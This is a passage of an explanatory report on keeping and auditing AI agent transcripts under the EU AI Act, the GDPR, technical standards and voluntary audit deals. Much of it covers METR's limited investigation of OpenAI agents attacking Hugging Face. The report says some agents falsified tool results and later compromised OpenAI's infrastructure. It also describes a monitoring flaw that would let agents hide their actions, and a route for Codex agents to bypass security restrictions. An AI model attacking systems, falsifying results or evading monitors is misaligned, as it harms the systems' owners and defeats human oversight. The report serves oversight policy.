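An agent's classification depends on its intended use, regardless of how long it works unattended. The listed uses include hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, education, policing, border control, the courts and the safe operation of critical infrastructure. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks within these areas, but it never exempts systems that profile individuals. For example, an agent that renames applicants' files would probably be exempt, but one that ranks the applicants would not.

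A company can also become a provider without developing anything. Under Article 25, a retailer that used a general-purpose agent to rank applicants would have changed the system's intended purpose, and would take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 12.

Even if the logging rules had been in force, they probably wouldn't have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The Act doesn't list hacking exercises as a use, and it exempts most research and testing before a system reaches the market. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to document and report serious incidents. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues pointed out that a draft EU code for these developers called for "root cause analysis" of incidents, but the EU hadn't described how to conduct one or what information to use.

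### How data-protection law limits retention

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, but doesn't set a standard number of days. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise, so a company can't use the minimum to justify keeping every transcript in full.

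The AI Act does not require the retailer to keep a log of the nightly-report run, so the retailer needs its own reason for keeping one, such as investigating security breaches, and a retention period that fits that reason. It might keep the full text for 60 days and the times, accounts and tool names for a year. The GDPR also requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. An investigator needs to know which twenty customers' records the agent read at call 143, but customer numbers are enough to identify them, so the log does not need a second copy of their email addresses. Customer numbers are still personal data because the retailer can connect them to people.

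The engineer has rights too. Using a security log to assess someone's performance is a new purpose that needs its own justification.

After an incident, the retailer could keep the relevant transcripts past their normal deletion date, because the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that a company needs for legal claims. It should suspend automatic deletion as soon as it suspects a breach. Otherwise, the 60-day schedule could destroy the evidence before anyone decides whether to investigate.

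### What the technical standards cover

When the EU recognises a technical standard as a way of meeting a rule, providers that follow the standard are legally presumed to comply with that rule. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Delays in producing such standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

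The international standards bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, in 2025. The draft covers events in all kinds of AI systems and doesn't list specific fields for agent actions. A company that adopted it would therefore still have to decide whether a refused tool call or a subagent launch counts as an event, and how much of each to record.

NIST, the US standards institute, has focused more directly on agents. In early 2026 it started an initiative on agent standards, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation. This work is more relevant to the retailer's problem with the borrowed account at call 143. But the concept paper is a request for comments and sets no requirements. For now, OpenTelemetry's unfinished conventions are more specific about tool calls than any of these documents.

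### Audit laws and voluntary promises

A legal duty to have an audit doesn't give the auditor access to raw agent transcripts unless the law or the auditor's contract specifically includes them. Without such a term, a developer could offer only policies, summaries and interviews. Illinois's SB 315 concerns outside audits of large AI developers. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, provides for a public register of AI auditors. A register could help a company avoid an auditor with a record of misconduct, but registration alone doesn't give an auditor access to a client's logs.

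The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying it agreed under the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls". An auditor can't enforce that promise in court, so access to transcripts depends on what each company agrees to.

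Earlier that month, Anthropic had made a more specific promise to give embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company, the same level of access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. This should include transcripts, since employees who study agent behaviour need to read them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in October METR described the ideal as access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

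### METR's terms at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best-documented example of outsiders reading a developer's agent transcripts. OpenAI set the period to be investigated as 26 June to 13 July. Their agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

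The agreement excluded several other questions that METR had proposed: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and repairs.

OpenAI initially invited the researchers for two days. They could read the logs only in its offices, where they stayed until ten each night, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI later invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. Ajeya Cotra of METR told the newspaper that they did not learn how the agents had organised themselves until the last day.

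The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves but could ask for more data. Most of the transcripts arrived only for the third visit, so a report written after the planned two days would have been based on a small, unrepresentative selection.

Computing limits also restricted what METR could do in the time available. OpenAI first allowed it to process 40 million tokens a minute and eventually raised this to 400 million. If 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, reading them all once would take 2.7 hours at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. A dozen searches, each reading every transcript, would take about 33 hours at the first limit and a little over three hours at the last.

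METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. METR accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave it free model credits for the analysis.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR was allowed to state whether redactions had affected the report. It wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

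#### What METR could conclude

These terms gave METR good evidence about what the agents did, but much less about why they did it or whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What METR could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Some agents falsified tool results | Transcripts of those agents | They did, and METR could give examples |
| No agent erased part of its transcript | Complete records from a source the agents couldn't alter | METR found no successful case in the period |
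| The research model would do worse in other circumstances | The ability to run the model | Nothing, since it couldn't run the model |
| A particular part of training caused the behaviour | Training data and earlier versions of the model | Nothing, since this was outside the scope |
| OpenAI's repairs work | The repaired systems, and tests of them | Nothing, since this was outside the scope |

The transcripts supplied for the third visit helped with the second claim, which needs nearly complete records. The limits on scope are harder to overcome, because transcripts from 7 to 13 July cannot show what agents did to OpenAI's own infrastructure the following week.

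METR had asked for more, proposing that outside experts be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, as The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This access would let an investigator test the third and fourth claims in the table.

#### Criticism and METR's defence

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure mattered more for judging the severity of the incident and OpenAI's repairs. His criticism carries some weight because one of his staff took part in the investigation. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, rejected intellectual property as a reason for restricting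 access. She argued that outside experts already examine nuclear and aircraft systems, even though the companies behind them also have secrets to protect.

METR says in its report that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It acknowledges that these considerations affected how it drafted, edited and redacted the report, but stands by its substantive conclusions. It praises OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and calls the exercise an "excellent precedent".

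METR's defence is reasonable, since OpenAI could have refused to let anyone in. But an investigator who hopes for another invitation has a reason to soften criticism, and readers can't tell which judgements this affected. This incentive is more likely to affect the report's emphasis and tone than its factual findings. The restricted scope is a bigger limitation, and METR disclosed it clearly. A legal right of access would address both problems, because investigators would no longer depend on the company's goodwill.

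#### Deeper access with less disclosure

METR and Redwood had deeper access in a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring system, from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a flaw agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with the user's full permissions. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

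OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public saw only a broad summary. Unlike in the Hugging Face investigation, the reviewers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI had also kept control over publication in June, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and needed approval from the company's communications and legal teams to release the results. An auditor's level of access therefore doesn't reliably predict how much the public will learn.

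### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations. At least three of them will receive agent transcripts or similar records of training and test runs.

| Assessor | Records of agent runs | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Training runs, with the available reasoning traces and rewards | Access covers only agreed claims, models and periods |
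| METR | Training and test runs, and monitoring records | The first assessment covers one large training run |
| Transluce | Many transcripts from earlier training and test runs | No publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Not specified; "deep access" to models and systems | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest assessment with a published duration, in which a team of six works inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the measures meant to control them. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Outsiders would find it hard to check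 why information was withheld.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a useful safeguard for its six-week project. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment and says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

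Critics argue that OpenAI has therefore not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

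Restrictions on quoting employees could also keep important evidence out of the public reports. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms under which Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited the conclusions. Monitoring records would be especially valuable in such a case, because Apollo might be able to use a gap in them to confirm the engineer's account without OpenAI's help.

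The same post notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this would be an audit in the ordinary sense, and it wouldn't always require sensitive material. To check OpenAI's 30-minute rule, for example, an auditor would mainly need a complete list of severe alerts, with the time of each page, the time of any pause and the evidence staff used to dismiss an alert.
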